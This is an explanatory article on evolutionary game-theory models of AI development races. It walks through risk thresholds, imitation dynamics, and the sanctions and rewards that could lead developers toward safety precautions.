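# Sanctions and rewards in AI development races: evolutionary game models

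## What do these models mean by an AI race, and how do they predict behaviour?

In an AI race, several developers, usually companies or states, compete to be the first to build a powerful AI system, and the winner takes most of the reward. Safety precautions such as testing a system, checking its data and waiting for ethical approval take time and money, so a developer that skips them can pull ahead. Rivals that fear falling behind may then skip them too, leaving every developer working less safely than it would have liked.

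An evolutionary game model of an AI race starts with a population of imaginary developers, each following a simple rule such as "always take precautions". Developers can drop their own rule for that of a more successful competitor, so some rules spread and others die out. The modeller can then add a sanction for carelessness or a reward for care, and see whether different rules spread.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early formal model of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success,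 from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, then at the Nash equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice alone, every team chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if μ is at least en. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent, while five teams each choose s = 1/5 and the chance is 80 percent. If the teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster with two teams rises to two thirds.

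Researchers still build models of this kind. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn modelled firms working towards artificial general intelligence and found that competition may push them to favour speed over safety (UChicago News, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds*). Analysts at RAND concluded from their own model that incentives will favour acceleration until the racers have ways to coordinate, though they concede that the model leaves out much of the complexity of present-day racing.

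### Why evolutionary game theory

The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues calculates the equilibrium directly, without modelling how teams reach it. They describe that process only informally, with each team trimming its safety a little and the others doing the same in response until they reach equilibrium, and they note in a footnote that a dynamic process could replace the direct calculation. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts started from this limitation in their 2019 research agenda, *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, objecting that the earlier model leaves out how teams change their strategies over time and doesn't include rewards or punishments.

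The other difficulty was that nobody had records of past AI races from which to estimate anything. In *To regulate or not*, the first full paper of the series and the first with Francisco Santos as a coauthor, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) appeal to the Collingridge dilemma: people can hardly predict what a technology will do until it is highly developed and widely adopted. The 2020 journal version calls the race "alleged" and adds that it may not matter much whether the race is real, since believing in it can produce the same behaviour.

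Han and colleagues' method assumes that developers copy more successful teams. To do this, a team only needs to see who is doing well, whereas computing a Nash equilibrium requires knowing the whole game and reasoning about what everyone else will do. They take this assumption from the general literature on social learning and offer no evidence that AI companies choose their safety practices this way. The closest they come is citing a press report to support the claim that competitors might cut corners to avoid falling behind.

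The method comes from biology. John Maynard Smith and George Price founded it in 1973 with a mathematical treatment of contests between animals (Han 2023, *Evolutionary game theory*). They treated payoffs as fitness, so a strategy that earns more leaves more descendants. In a population of firms, a strategy that earns more spreads because other firms imitate it.

The papers model an AI race as a game called DSAIR. Two developers work through a number of development steps toward supremacy in some domain, which could be as narrow as chess or as wide as general intelligence. At every step, each developer plays either SAFE, which costs money and is slow, or UNSAFE, which is free and fast but risks losing everything gained so far. Whoever finishes first takes a large prize. In the basic game, the risk falls on the developer who took it, and Han and colleagues thought this set AI apart from other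 dangers game theorists had studied. In models of climate change, everyone shares the harm but nobody wants to pay to prevent it, while a nuclear power is in little direct danger from its own arsenal.

### From a payoff table to a moving population

A hunting game, a textbook favourite with no AI in it, is enough to show the machinery. Two hunters each decide whether to go after a stag or a hare. A stag takes two people. A hare takes one, and feeds one less well. A payoff matrix lists what a player earns for each pairing of its own choice with its partner's:

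| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player hunts stag** | 5 | 0 |
| **Player hunts hare** | 3 | 3 |

The payoff π(A,B) is what a player using strategy A earns against a player using B. Here π(stag, hare) is 0 and π(hare, stag) is 3.

Now take a population of Z = 10 hunters in which everybody meets everybody else, an arrangement that Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, calls well-mixed. If k of them use strategy A, an A player earns on average

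P_A(k) = [(k − 1) π(A,A) + (Z − k) π(A,B)] / (Z − 1).

Which strategy does better depends on how many players use each one. With six stag hunters, each meets five other stag hunters and four hare hunters, and earns an average of 25/9, or about 2.8. A hare hunter earns 3, which is more. With seven stag hunters, each earns 30/9, or about 3.3, so hunting stag becomes the better choice.

**Imitation.** From time to time one player, earning f_A, looks at another, earning f_B, and decides whether to copy. The probability of copying follows the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a formula in physics:

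p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

The selection intensity, β, sets how strongly payoffs influence who copies whom. Suppose a hunter who earns 3 considers copying one who earns 5. The probability of copying is 50 percent at β = 0, where payoffs make no difference, 55 percent at β = 0.1, 88 percent at β = 1, and nearly 100 percent at β = 10. Mistakes remain possible, since at β = 1 the richer hunter still copies the poorer one 12 percent of the time. The effect of β also depends on the units of payoff. If every payoff is multiplied by ten, β = 0.1 has the same effect that β = 1 had before. Han notes that weak selection is common in nature, while studies of social settings have mostly reported strong selection.

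If players only imitated each other, nothing would change once they all used the same strategy. The models therefore include mutation, in which a player occasionally tries a random strategy, by mistake or out of curiosity. For convenience, Han and colleagues assume that mutation is so rare that each new strategy has either taken over or vanished before the next one appears. If a contest among the ten hunters lasts 300 updates and a mutation occurs once in a million updates, the population is mixed about 0.03 percent of the time. The rest of the time, everyone hunts stag or everyone hunts hare, so the modeller only needs to track the jumps between these uniform states.

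**Fixation probability.** The chance of such a jump is the probability that a single mutant's strategy spreads to the whole population. Let D(j) be the mutants' average payoff minus the others' when there are j mutants. Under the Fermi rule the probability comes to

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−β[D(1) + … + D(i)])), with the sum running over i from 1 to Z − 1.

At β = 0 every term in the sum equals 1, so ρ = 1/Z, and a single mutant in a population of ten hunters takes over by chance 10 percent of the time. At β = 0.1 a lone stag hunter among hare hunters takes over with probability 4.9 percent, and a lone hare hunter among stag hunters with probability 9.8 percent. Both probabilities are below 10 percent because each mutant starts out earning less than the others. The initial disadvantage is much larger for the stag hunter, who earns nothing at first.

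The **stationary distribution** is the share of time that the population spends in each uniform state over a long run, as it keeps switching between the two. Switches in each direction must balance, so the share of time in "all hare" multiplied by 4.9 percent must equal the share in "all stag" multiplied by 9.8 percent. That gives about 67 percent hare and 33 percent stag. At β = 1, the same calculation gives 99.9 percent hare. With more than two strategies, the modeller puts all the fixation probabilities into a transition matrix, assuming that a mutant is equally likely to try any of the other strategies, and finds the one set of shares that the matrix leaves unchanged.

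**Risk dominance.** Often one only wants to know which of two strategies prevails, and for that there is a shortcut. A's chance of taking over from B, divided by B's chance of taking over from A, equals e raised to the power β[D(1) + … + D(Z − 1)]. For the stag hunters that sum is −7, whatever β may be. Changing β makes the advantage of hare hunting larger or smaller but cannot reverse it. In a large population the sum is positive, and A prevails, when

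π(A,A) + π(A,B) > π(B,A) + π(B,B).

A is then risk-dominant over B. The stag side of the inequality is 5 + 0 = 5 and the hare side is 3 + 3 = 6, so hare wins. Dividing by two gives the intuition: against an even mix of partners a stag hunter can expect 2.5 and a hare hunter 3. (In small populations the exact test weights the four payoffs slightly differently. With a hundred players this matters only when the two sides are nearly equal.)

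Yet everyone would be better off if all hunted stag, getting 5 each instead of 3. Imitation can keep a population in the arrangement with the lower payoff most of the time. Han and colleagues look for the same mismatch in the AI race, between the behaviour that spreads and the behaviour that gives developers the highest average payoff. They see a case for intervening when safe work has the highest average payoff but unsafe work spreads.

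### What counts as a prediction

A prediction in this literature is a stationary distribution. If a model gives "always unsafe" a frequency of 90 percent, with the usual population of 100 developers and rare mutation, the simulated population spends 90 percent of its time in the state where all 100 ignore safety. This does not mean that 90 of the 100 ignore safety on any given day, let alone that a particular company will do so with probability 0.9. Han and colleagues call the developers "virtual players".

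The percentages are less reliable than the thresholds. Nobody estimated β from the conduct of real companies, and in the example of the hunters, a different β can turn 67 percent into 99.9. A population of a hundred developers is also far larger than the handful at the frontier of AI today. And long-run averages give no timescale, so a population may stay in an unlikely state for a very long time before the right mutant appears. Risk dominance is more reliable because, once the population is large, it depends only on the payoffs. The useful results are therefore conditional, such as "if the risk of disaster is above this level, given this gain in speed, then safe conduct prevails".

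Applying a condition like that requires values for the risk and the gain. Han writes that even if regulators had a good idea of how long a race would last, they would need data on both quantities, which usually do not exist early in a technology's life. This lack of data, which led these researchers to use models in the first place, also makes the model hard to apply.

### From the 2019 agenda to 2026

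Han and colleagues' research agenda had three parts: a basic model of the race, peer incentives (sanctions and rewards that competitors hand out at their own cost), and institutional incentives from a body outside the race. An appendix contained a small two-team model. When the prize was large, teams that always played UNSAFE came to dominate over a wide range of risks. Conditional players, who open with SAFE and then copy their rival's last move, did not prevent this. They do well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard game about cooperation, but here opening with SAFE let the faster team pull ahead. Han and colleagues took this as a sign that incentives would have to act on the speed of development.

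The full basic model followed in 2020 and a study of sanctions in 2021. Two more papers appeared in 2022, one on voluntary safety commitments and one on races in which some developers have many more connections than others. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* and found two large gaps. Most models still assume that the winner takes everything, although open and proprietary AI systems may continue to coexist, each with its own customers. The models also leave out users, whose trust or distrust could speed up or slow down a race.

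## When does a race need sanctions or rewards at all?

In *To regulate or not*, Han and colleagues compare developers' payoffs, first for a single round and then for the whole race, to find the races in which unsafe work spreads even though safe work would give developers higher payoffs. They count only developers' payoffs as welfare, which leaves out harm to outsiders.

### The payoffs in one round

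In each round two developers share a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. A developer that plays SAFE moves at speed 1 and pays a cost c for its precautions. A developer that plays UNSAFE pays nothing and moves at speed s, which is greater than 1. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, the values Han and colleagues use in most of their two-developer examples, the payoffs to the developer named on the left are:

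| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| **UNSAFE** | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

Only the risk of disaster can give a developer a reason to play SAFE. If we ignore that risk, a developer earns more by playing UNSAFE whatever its rival does. Two unsafe developers also earn more than two safe ones, because they split the same market without paying for precautions.

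The full version of the game also includes a chance that outsiders discover the unsafe work and refuse to use the product for that round. This hardly matters in a short race, because the offender loses a round of sales but keeps its place in the race. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) therefore leaves detection out for short races. The calculations below do the same, but include detection for long races, where it matters a great deal.

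### The payoffs over the whole race

Suppose the race takes W = 100 steps and the prize is B = 10,000. Two developers who always play SAFE (the strategy AS) finish together after 100 rounds and split the prize. Each gets 5,000, or 50 per round. Each also earns 1 per round from the market, for an average of 51 per round.

A developer who always plays UNSAFE (AU) covers the same distance in 100/1.5 rounds, or about 67. Against a safe rival, it wins the whole prize, which averages 150 per round, and earns another 2.4 per round from the market. Against another unsafe developer, it gets half the prize, or 75 per round, and earns 2 per round from the market.

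An unsafe developer can also lose everything. The disaster risk, p_r, is the probability of this for a developer who never takes precautions, and one who skips them half the time runs half the risk. AU's payoffs therefore shrink by a factor of 1 − p_r. With p_r = 0.6, the averages per round are:

| | Rival is AS | Rival is AU |
|---|---|---|
| **AS** | B/2W + 1 = 51 | 0.6 |
| **AU** | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + 2.4) = 60.96 | (1 − p_r)(sB/2W + 2) = 30.8 |

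If every developer plays safe, each earns 51. A single developer who switches to always unsafe (AU) earns 60.96, even with a 60 percent chance of losing everything, and leaves its rival with 0.6. Once every developer has switched, each earns 30.8.

### Two thresholds and three zones

Whether all-safe beats all-unsafe depends on p_r. When the prize is large enough to swamp the market income, the comparison is between B/2W and (1 − p_r)sB/2W. Safety is better for the developers as a group when

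p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Whether safety also spreads is a matter of risk dominance, meaning which strategy does better against an even mix of both. AS wins half a prize from a safe rival and nothing from an unsafe one. AU wins a whole prize from a safe rival and half a prize from an unsafe one, so it collects three halves where AS collects one, and collects them s times as fast. AS prevails only if B/2W is larger than (1 − p_r)3sB/2W, which means

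p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

For s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78 (0.34 and 0.775 with market income included). They divide races into three zones.

When the probability of disaster, p_r, is above 0.78, the race is in what Han and colleagues call the compliance zone. Disaster is so likely that safe work spreads and gives developers the higher payoff, so a regulator has nothing to correct. When p_r is below 0.33, the race is in the innovation zone, where unsafe work spreads and gives the higher payoff. At p_r = 0.1, for example, the payoff per developer is 69.3 if everyone works unsafely and 51 if everyone works safely, so a rule that enforced safety would reduce it by about a quarter. In the dilemma zone between the two thresholds, developers would get a higher payoff if they all worked safely, but unsafe work spreads. Han and colleagues see a need for sanctions or rewards in a short race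 only in this zone.

A larger speed advantage raises both thresholds. If skipping precautions triples a developer's speed, they rise to 0.67 and 0.89. If it makes a developer only slightly faster, they fall to about 0 and 0.67, and the dilemma zone covers two thirds of all possible risks. Unsafe work spreads even when the gain in speed is tiny, because the slightest lead wins the whole prize.

The predicted behaviour changes abruptly at the upper threshold. In a population of 100 with only AS and AU, and with selection intensity β = 0.1, the share of time in which everyone plays unsafe falls from 91 percent at p_r = 0.776 to under 10 percent at p_r = 0.780. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares the play of language models with evolutionary predictions, and its benchmark has a similar jump, with predicted unsafe play of 99.2 percent at low risk, 98.0 percent at medium risk and 1.9 percent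 at high risk. Near the threshold, a regulator who misjudged the risk by a few percentage points could therefore expect mostly safe play when the model predicts mostly unsafe play, or the reverse.

The innovation zone also depends on Han and colleagues' choice to average payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers win the same total prize money as two safe ones, but in 67 rounds instead of 100, so the prize adds more to their average payoff. If developers cared about total winnings instead, safety would pay better at almost any risk above zero and the innovation zone would almost disappear, but unsafe work would still spread up to a risk of about 0.67. Averaging per round makes sense if a developer that finishes early can move on to something equally lucrative, or if having the technology sooner is valuable in itself. It is harder to defend for a one-time prize.

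### The dilemma zone contains two different games

Han and colleagues' payoffs produce two different games within the dilemma zone, which they treat as a single problem. The figures that follow are new calculations from their payoff matrix.

It turns on what a developer should do when its rival is safe. Playing AU then earns (1 − p_r)sB/W, and playing AS earns B/2W. AU is the better reply if

p_r < 1 − 1/(2s),

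which is about 0.67 when s = 1.5. Against an unsafe rival, AU is the better reply at any risk up to 0.99, because a safe developer has no chance of the prize.

When p_r is between 0.33 and 0.67, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because AU is the better reply to every strategy even though everyone would be better off if all played safe. At p_r = 0.6, a single unsafe newcomer has about a 65 percent chance of taking over a safe population of 100.

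When p_r is between 0.67 and 0.78, the game resembles the stag hunt. At p_r = 0.75, a developer facing a safe rival earns 51 by staying safe and 38.1 by cutting corners. Facing an unsafe rival, it earns 0.6 by staying safe and 19.25 by cutting corners. Each developer therefore does best by matching its rival, and safety becomes the better choice once more than about 59 percent of developers are safe. AU is still risk-dominant, so a stationary distribution puts the population in the all-unsafe state nearly all the time. But a single unsafe newcomer now has only about a one-in-a-trillion chance of taking over a safe population, and a safe newcomer is even less likely to take over an unsafe one. Because both takeovers are so rare, the population would in practice stay where it started.

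In the prisoner's dilemma, an incentive has to stay in place, because developers are tempted to work unsafely again as soon as the regulator withdraws it. In the coordination game, a temporary incentive could be enough if it carried the population past the tipping point. That point is about 81 percent of developers working safely at the same time when p_r = 0.7, and about 59 percent when p_r = 0.75.

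The payoffs also determine how strong an incentive would have to be. Suppose an outside body charged every unsafe developer a fixed amount per round. At p_r = 0.6, a charge of 10 would remove the gain from cheating on a safe rival and turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Safe work would become risk-dominant at a charge of just over 20, and the better reply even to an unsafe rival at just over 30.

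### Why conditional safety fails in a short race

Developers might be able to police each other without an outside body by using the conditional strategy (CS), which starts with SAFE and then copies the rival's last move. If the rival is unsafe, a CS developer drops its own precautions after the first round, so the rival gains only one round's advantage.

In a short AI race, a lead gained in one round is enough to win the whole prize. An AU developer covers 1.5 steps in the first round and a CS developer covers 1. Both then move at the same speed, so AU keeps its half-step lead, finishes a third of a round earlier and takes all 10,000. At p_r = 0.6, AU averages 60.80 against CS, only slightly less than the 60.96 it averages against a developer who never retaliates. CS averages 1.98 against AU. CS prevails over AU when the risk is above 0.769, compared with 0.775 for AS, so retaliation lowers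 the threshold by less than one percentage point. Han and colleagues likewise report that adding a conditional strategy does not change the dynamics.

However, CS fails only because AU finishes a fraction of a round earlier and the winner takes everything, however small its lead. Han and colleagues' formula lets a race end partway through a round. If developers could finish only at the end of a round, both would finish in round 67, when AU would have covered 100.5 steps and CS exactly 100, and they would share the prize under the rule for ties. CS would then prevail over AU at any risk above about 0.34, which is almost the whole dilemma zone. With s = 1.5, such a tie occurs for two out of every three race lengths. A market in which near-ties split the prize could therefore give a different result, but nobody knows how finely a real race would separate the winner from the runner-up, so this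 is not an argument for relying on retaliation.

### Does a long race need more risk-taking?

So far the prize has been worth far more per round than the market, 100 against 4. Han and colleagues call this the early regime. In the late regime, the prize is so distant that developers earn mainly from the market. With the same prize and W = 1,000,000 steps, B/W is 0.01, and speed hardly matters. Han and colleagues find that the dilemma then reverses. Developers play safe when they would earn more by taking risks, so regulators may need to encourage risk-taking.

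To check this, detection has to come back in. With probability p_fo, outsiders discover that a developer has skipped precautions, and it sells nothing that round. A safe rival then takes the entire market. If both developers are unsafe and outsiders catch only one, the other takes everything. With p_fo = 0.5, the round payoffs are:

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | 1 | 1.8 |
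| **UNSAFE** | 1.2 | 1.5 |

When a safe developer competes with an unsafe one, detection raises the safe developer's payoff from 0.6 to 1.8 and lowers the unsafe developer's from 2.4 to 1.2, so the safe developer now earns more.

The thresholds follow as before, except that the prize drops out. All-safe beats all-unsafe when b/2 − c > (1 − p_r)(1 − p_fo²)b/2, or

p_r > 1 − (b − 2c) / [b(1 − p_fo²)].

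AS is risk-dominant over AU when its two round payoffs add up to more than AU's two payoffs multiplied by 1 − p_r. Han and colleagues' own condition for CS is p_r > 1/2 − (b − 2c)/[2b(1 − p_fo²)]. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, these conditions give:

| Detection probability | All-safe pays more than all-unsafe | AS prevails over AU | CS prevails over AU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above p_r = 0.50 | above p_r = 0.64 | above p_r = 0.25 |
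| 0.5 | above p_r = 0.33 | at any p_r | above p_r = 0.17 |

In a population with only AS and AU and no detection, risks between 0.50 and 0.64 create the familiar dilemma, where safety would yield a higher payoff but unsafe work spreads. Nobody needs to encourage risk-taking in this population. The same holds for other values of b, c and s, as long as the market is worth more than the precautions cost and two safe developers still make a profit. Under those conditions, and without detection, the risk at which AS prevails is always higher than the risk at which safety starts to yield the higher payoff.

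The claim is right when the detection probability is 0.5. At p_r = 0.2, an all-unsafe population would earn 1.2 per developer and an all-safe one 1.0, yet with β = 0.1 the population spends about 96 percent of its time safe. Each developer earns more by being safe whatever its rival does, partly because it gets the whole market whenever outsiders catch an unsafe competitor. For these payoffs, setting the two conditions equal shows that the dilemma changes direction at a detection probability of about 0.175. Resolving the dilemma requires more safety below that probability and more risk-taking above it. Above about 0.71 there is no dilemma, because detection makes unsafe work so unprofitable that safety earns the most at any level of risk.

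"Encouraging risk-taking" can then mean monitoring less. At p_r = 0.2, removing detection would let unsafe work spread and raise the average payoff from 1.0 to 1.6. Han and colleagues also recommend less monitoring in this region, though the gain goes only to developers.

Conditionally safe developers (CS) are a separate reason for the claim, and they explain it when there is no detection. In a long race, CS loses almost nothing by falling half a step behind an unsafe rival, and it soon matches the rival's market share. At p_r = 0.4 without detection, the payoff is 1.2 if everyone is unsafe and 1.0 if everyone is safe. A population with only always-safe (AS) and always-unsafe (AU) developers is unsafe 99.5 percent of the time. Adding CS lowers that to about 14 percent, so the population is mostly safe even though its payoff would be higher if it were unsafe.

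This second argument is weaker than it looks. Against AU, a CS developer plays UNSAFE in every round but the first, so it should face almost the full disaster risk, because risk grows with the share of unsafe rounds. In Han and colleagues' payoff matrix it faces none, and collects the full market income of 2 per round while its equally careless rival expects 2(1 − p_r). The incentives paper by Han and colleagues ties the risk to precautions that the winning team has skipped, which might exempt the loser, but *To regulate or not* ties it to each developer's own conduct. If CS bears the risk its conduct implies, it prevails over AU only where safety also yields the higher payoff, which without detection means p_r above 0.50. The share of time spent unsafe at p_r = 0.4 then rises from 14 to about 77 percent, and most of the supposed excess of caution disappears. In their supplement, Han and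 colleagues reach the same threshold by letting an unsafe developer's disaster wipe out its rival's payoff as well.

The case for encouraging risk-taking is sound when outsiders have a fair chance of catching unsafe developers, but when they have almost no chance, it depends on exempting conditional developers from the risk.

In *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022) state that, in the late regime, safety pays better and AS prevails when p_r is *below* the relevant threshold. This is almost certainly a misprint. A higher risk of disaster lowers only the payoff from unsafe work, so safety must win above the threshold, as their own figure caption shows. Their formula for the AS threshold also gives 0.64 for these values at every detection probability, although they vary that probability from 0 to 1. The correct threshold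 falls as the detection probability rises and reaches zero when that probability is about 0.49. Cimpeanu and colleagues also repeat the claim that the late dilemma calls for more risk-taking, but their population contains only AS and AU, and for that population the claim is wrong when detection is rare.

Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022), writing for a general audience, conclude that the races due to end soonest are the most important to regulate. The thresholds for AS and AU without detection support this conclusion, because the dilemma zone is wider in shorter races. It covers risks from 0.34 to 0.775 in a race of 100 steps, from 0.45 to 0.68 in one of 10,000, and from 0.50 to 0.64 in one of a million. They also want regulators to estimate how long each race is likely to last before choosing rules for it. At a risk of 0.4, the best policy would depend on the race's length, because making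 all developers work safely would raise their earnings in a 100-step race but lower them in a million-step race without detection.

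## What happens when developers slow down unsafe rivals?

Copying an unsafe rival comes too late in a short race, because the rival keeps the lead it gained in the first round. A developer could instead try to take that lead away. In their 2021 study of sanctions, Han and colleagues add a punishing strategy called PS. A developer using PS plays SAFE in every round, and whenever its rival plays UNSAFE, it slows that rival down in the next round.

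Han and colleagues have in mind sanctions such as reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media, or refusing to share work with companies that ignore safety. Sanctioning slows PS by s_α and its rival by s_β, so from the second round on, PS moves at speed 1 − s_α and an always-unsafe rival (AU) at speed s − s_β. The penalty stays the same however often the rival offends. Against a safe rival, PS has nothing to punish and earns the same as an always-safe developer (AS).

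A PS player always sees what its rival did, and an AU player never retaliates or changes its behavior during a race. The sanction therefore works only by lowering AU's payoff, which makes players less likely to copy it.

### Sanctions that cost both sides the same speed

Suppose first that punisher and target lose the same amount of speed, so that s_α = s_β. If that amount is at least s, neither of them moves forward and the race never ends. AU then earns nothing, while PS goes on paying for its precautions and averages −1 per round. With the values used so far (b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000), PS is risk-dominant over AU when

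51 − 1 > (1 − p_r) × 77,

which means a disaster risk above 0.35. When the prize is large enough for market income not to matter, the condition becomes p_r > 1 − 1/s, or 0.33. That is the lower edge of the dilemma zone, so PS prevails over AU throughout the zone.

A weaker sanction leaves AU moving, and AU still wins, because it is still half a step per round faster than the punisher. It covers s steps in the first round and the remaining W − s steps at speed s − s_α. The race therefore lasts

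r = 1 + (W − s)/(s − s_α) = (W − s_α)/(s − s_α) rounds.

AU collects the whole prize, which averages (1 − p_r)B/r per round, and PS collects none of it. Leaving out market income, PS is risk-dominant when

B/2W > (1 − p_r)(sB/2W + B/r),

which rearranges to

p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

| Speed lost by each side | Speed afterwards (PS / AU) | Rounds in the race | AU's prize per round, if no disaster | PS prevails over AU above |
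|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 1.5 | 67 | 150 | p_r = 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 / 1 | 99.5 | 100.5 | p_r = 0.72 |
| 1 | 0 / 0.5 | 198 | 50.5 | p_r = 0.60 |
| 1.125 | −0.125 / 0.375 | 264 | 37.9 | p_r = 0.56 |
| 1.5 or more | no progress | no end | 0 | p_r = 0.33 |

Market income raises the thresholds for losses of 1 and 1.125 to about 0.62 and 0.58, because AU earns all of that income once the punisher stops advancing.

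The preprint and the journal version both mistakenly print the last term of the condition as 2Wr instead of 2W/r and state that the condition is easier to meet when r is small. With 2Wr, a sanction of 1 would need a risk above 0.9999 to work, and the formula would not give the thresholds that Han and colleagues report, which are 1 − 1/(3s) for no sanction and 1 − 1/s for a full stop. A longer race makes the condition easier to meet. The corrected formula supports their practical conclusion that the punisher should slow its rival as much as it can.

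The unsafe developer wins in every row of the table except the last. The sanction delays the victory, so the same 10,000 is spread over 198 rounds instead of 67 and earnings per round fall. This result, like the innovation zone, depends on averaging payoffs per round. If developers compared total winnings instead, PS would prevail above a risk of 0.67 whether the sanction was 0.1 or 1.4. The sanction would then matter only if it stopped AU or let the punisher win. Delay does hurt real companies, which must pay salaries and investors while they wait, but the model doesn't include a separate estimate of that harm.

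The speeds in the table are also extreme. At a sanction of 1, the punisher has stopped its own project to hold back a rival, and at 1.125 its speed is negative, which Han and colleagues interpret as destroying existing development. A company that could change strategy halfway through would probably stop punishing and go back to selling its products, since it cannot win the prize either way. A PS player cannot do this, because each strategy is fixed for the whole race.

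### Why an inefficient sanction can work here

In most research on cooperation, a sanction that harms the punisher as much as the target is not worthwhile. The standard setting is the public goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common fund. The fund grows and is shared equally among all members, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each member does best by keeping their own money and still taking a share of the fund.

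Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, measured how effective punishment has to be. They had 120 people play ten rounds in groups of four. Each player received 20 coins per round and got back 0.4 coins for every coin anyone in the group contributed. After seeing the contributions, players could pay one coin to take 1, 2, 3 or 4 coins from another member, depending on the version of the game. A control group could not punish.

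Contributions fell over time when players could not punish, and also when each coin spent on punishment removed only one coin from the target. They held roughly steady when each coin removed two, and rose when it removed three or four. In the last two rounds, 75 percent of players contributed everything when each coin removed four, compared with 2 percent where nobody could punish. When each coin removed only one, groups earned less overall than groups without punishment. Egas and Riedl (2008), in *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, varied both the cost and the impact of punishment and found that cooperation lasted only when punishment cost the punisher little and took a lot from the target. The effect of punishment also depends strongly on the ratio of its cost to the damage it does in the evolutionary model of Vukov, Pinheiro and colleagues (2013),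 *Reward from Punishment Does Not Emerge at All Costs*.

The condition for risk dominance explains why. Where AU is risk-dominant over AS, its two payoffs add up to more than those of AS. A sanction can close that gap only if the unsafe player loses more from it than the punisher does. If both lose the same amount, the gap stays the same, however large the sanction.

In the race, however, both sides lose the same amount of speed, and speed is worth far more to the winner than to the loser. At p_r = 0.7, with each side giving up 1, the payoffs change as follows:

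| Payoff per round | Without the sanction | With the sanction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe developer against AU | 0.6 | −1.0 | 1.6 |
| AU against a safe developer | 45.7 | 16.3 | 29.4 |

The safe developer was going to lose the race anyway, so slowing down costs it only a little market income, while AU loses about 18 times as much. A sanction that looks inefficient when measured in speed is therefore much more efficient, measured in payoff, than any that Nikiforakis and Normann tried. Han and colleagues note that in other social dilemmas, by contrast, punishment promotes cooperation only if it is highly cost-efficient. Judging by the payoffs, this difference seems to come less from how punishment works than from measuring sanctions in speed rather than payoff, and from the rule that the winner takes everything.

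The advantage disappears in a long race, where developers earn mainly from the market. Slowing both developers by the same amount increases the ratio of their speeds, so the faster one's market share grows. AU's market income against a safe rival rises from 2.4 to 2.67 per round if each side loses 0.5 in speed, and to 4, the whole market, if each loses 1. In a race of a million steps, an equal sanction would benefit the unsafe developer it was meant to punish, at least if outsiders never detect unsafe work.

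Newer evidence complicates the experimental side of the comparison. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game at once, in 360 conditions with 7,100 participants. On average, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what players had, but lowered a measure of group earnings from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second round of experiments, earnings fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, and the drop was not quite statistically significant. Punishment cut earnings by 44 percent in some settings and raised them by 43 percent in others. The best predictor of its effect, by far, was whether players could talk to each other. The impact of a punishment relative to its cost added almost no predictive value.

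This is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments, in which effectiveness decided the outcome. Alsobay and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical model may have missed the effect by fitting quirks of the data. But Nikiforakis and Normann varied only effectiveness and did not let players communicate, so effectiveness may matter mainly in groups that cannot communicate. AI developers can communicate, but the race model does not include this.

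The model also leaves out retaliation, though a company whose rival has reported it to the authorities usually has ways to retaliate. In Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment, players never learned who had punished them. Their paper cites a separate study by Nikiforakis in which players could punish back. In that study, cooperation fell and groups earned less than they did with no punishment.

### Safe developers who leave the punishing to others

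Imposing a sanction lowers the sanctioner's own payoff, so everyone would rather someone else did it. Alsobay and colleagues describe punishment as itself a public good, since the whole group gains when free-riders cooperate but no individual has a reason to punish them. People who cooperate but never punish are called second-order free-riders. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Egoistic punishment outcompetes altruistic punishment in the spatial public goods game*, treat them as the central puzzle of costly punishment, because in most models second-order free-riders earn more than punishers and replace them.

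AS developers are the second-order free-riders of the AI race. As long as everyone is safe, AS and PS both earn 51 per round, so the population can drift between them by chance. Once enough developers have stopped punishing, AU can invade again. Han and colleagues describe the resulting cycle from AU to PS to AS and back to AU.

The cycle matters more than the thresholds suggest. The table below gives new calculations from their payoffs, with their population of 100 and selection intensity of β = 0.01, for a sanction that costs each side a speed of 1. It shows the share of time in which everyone works unsafely:

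| Strategies in the population | p_r = 0.70 | p_r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| AS and AU | 99.99% | 96% |
| PS and AU | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| AS, PS and AU | 95.5% | 49% |

At risk levels of 0.70 and 0.75, safe developers who punish unsafe ones (PS) are comfortably risk-dominant over unsafe developers (AU), and unsafe work would almost vanish if every safe developer punished. When safe developers who don't punish are added, most of the unsafe work returns at a risk of 0.70 and about half of it at 0.75.

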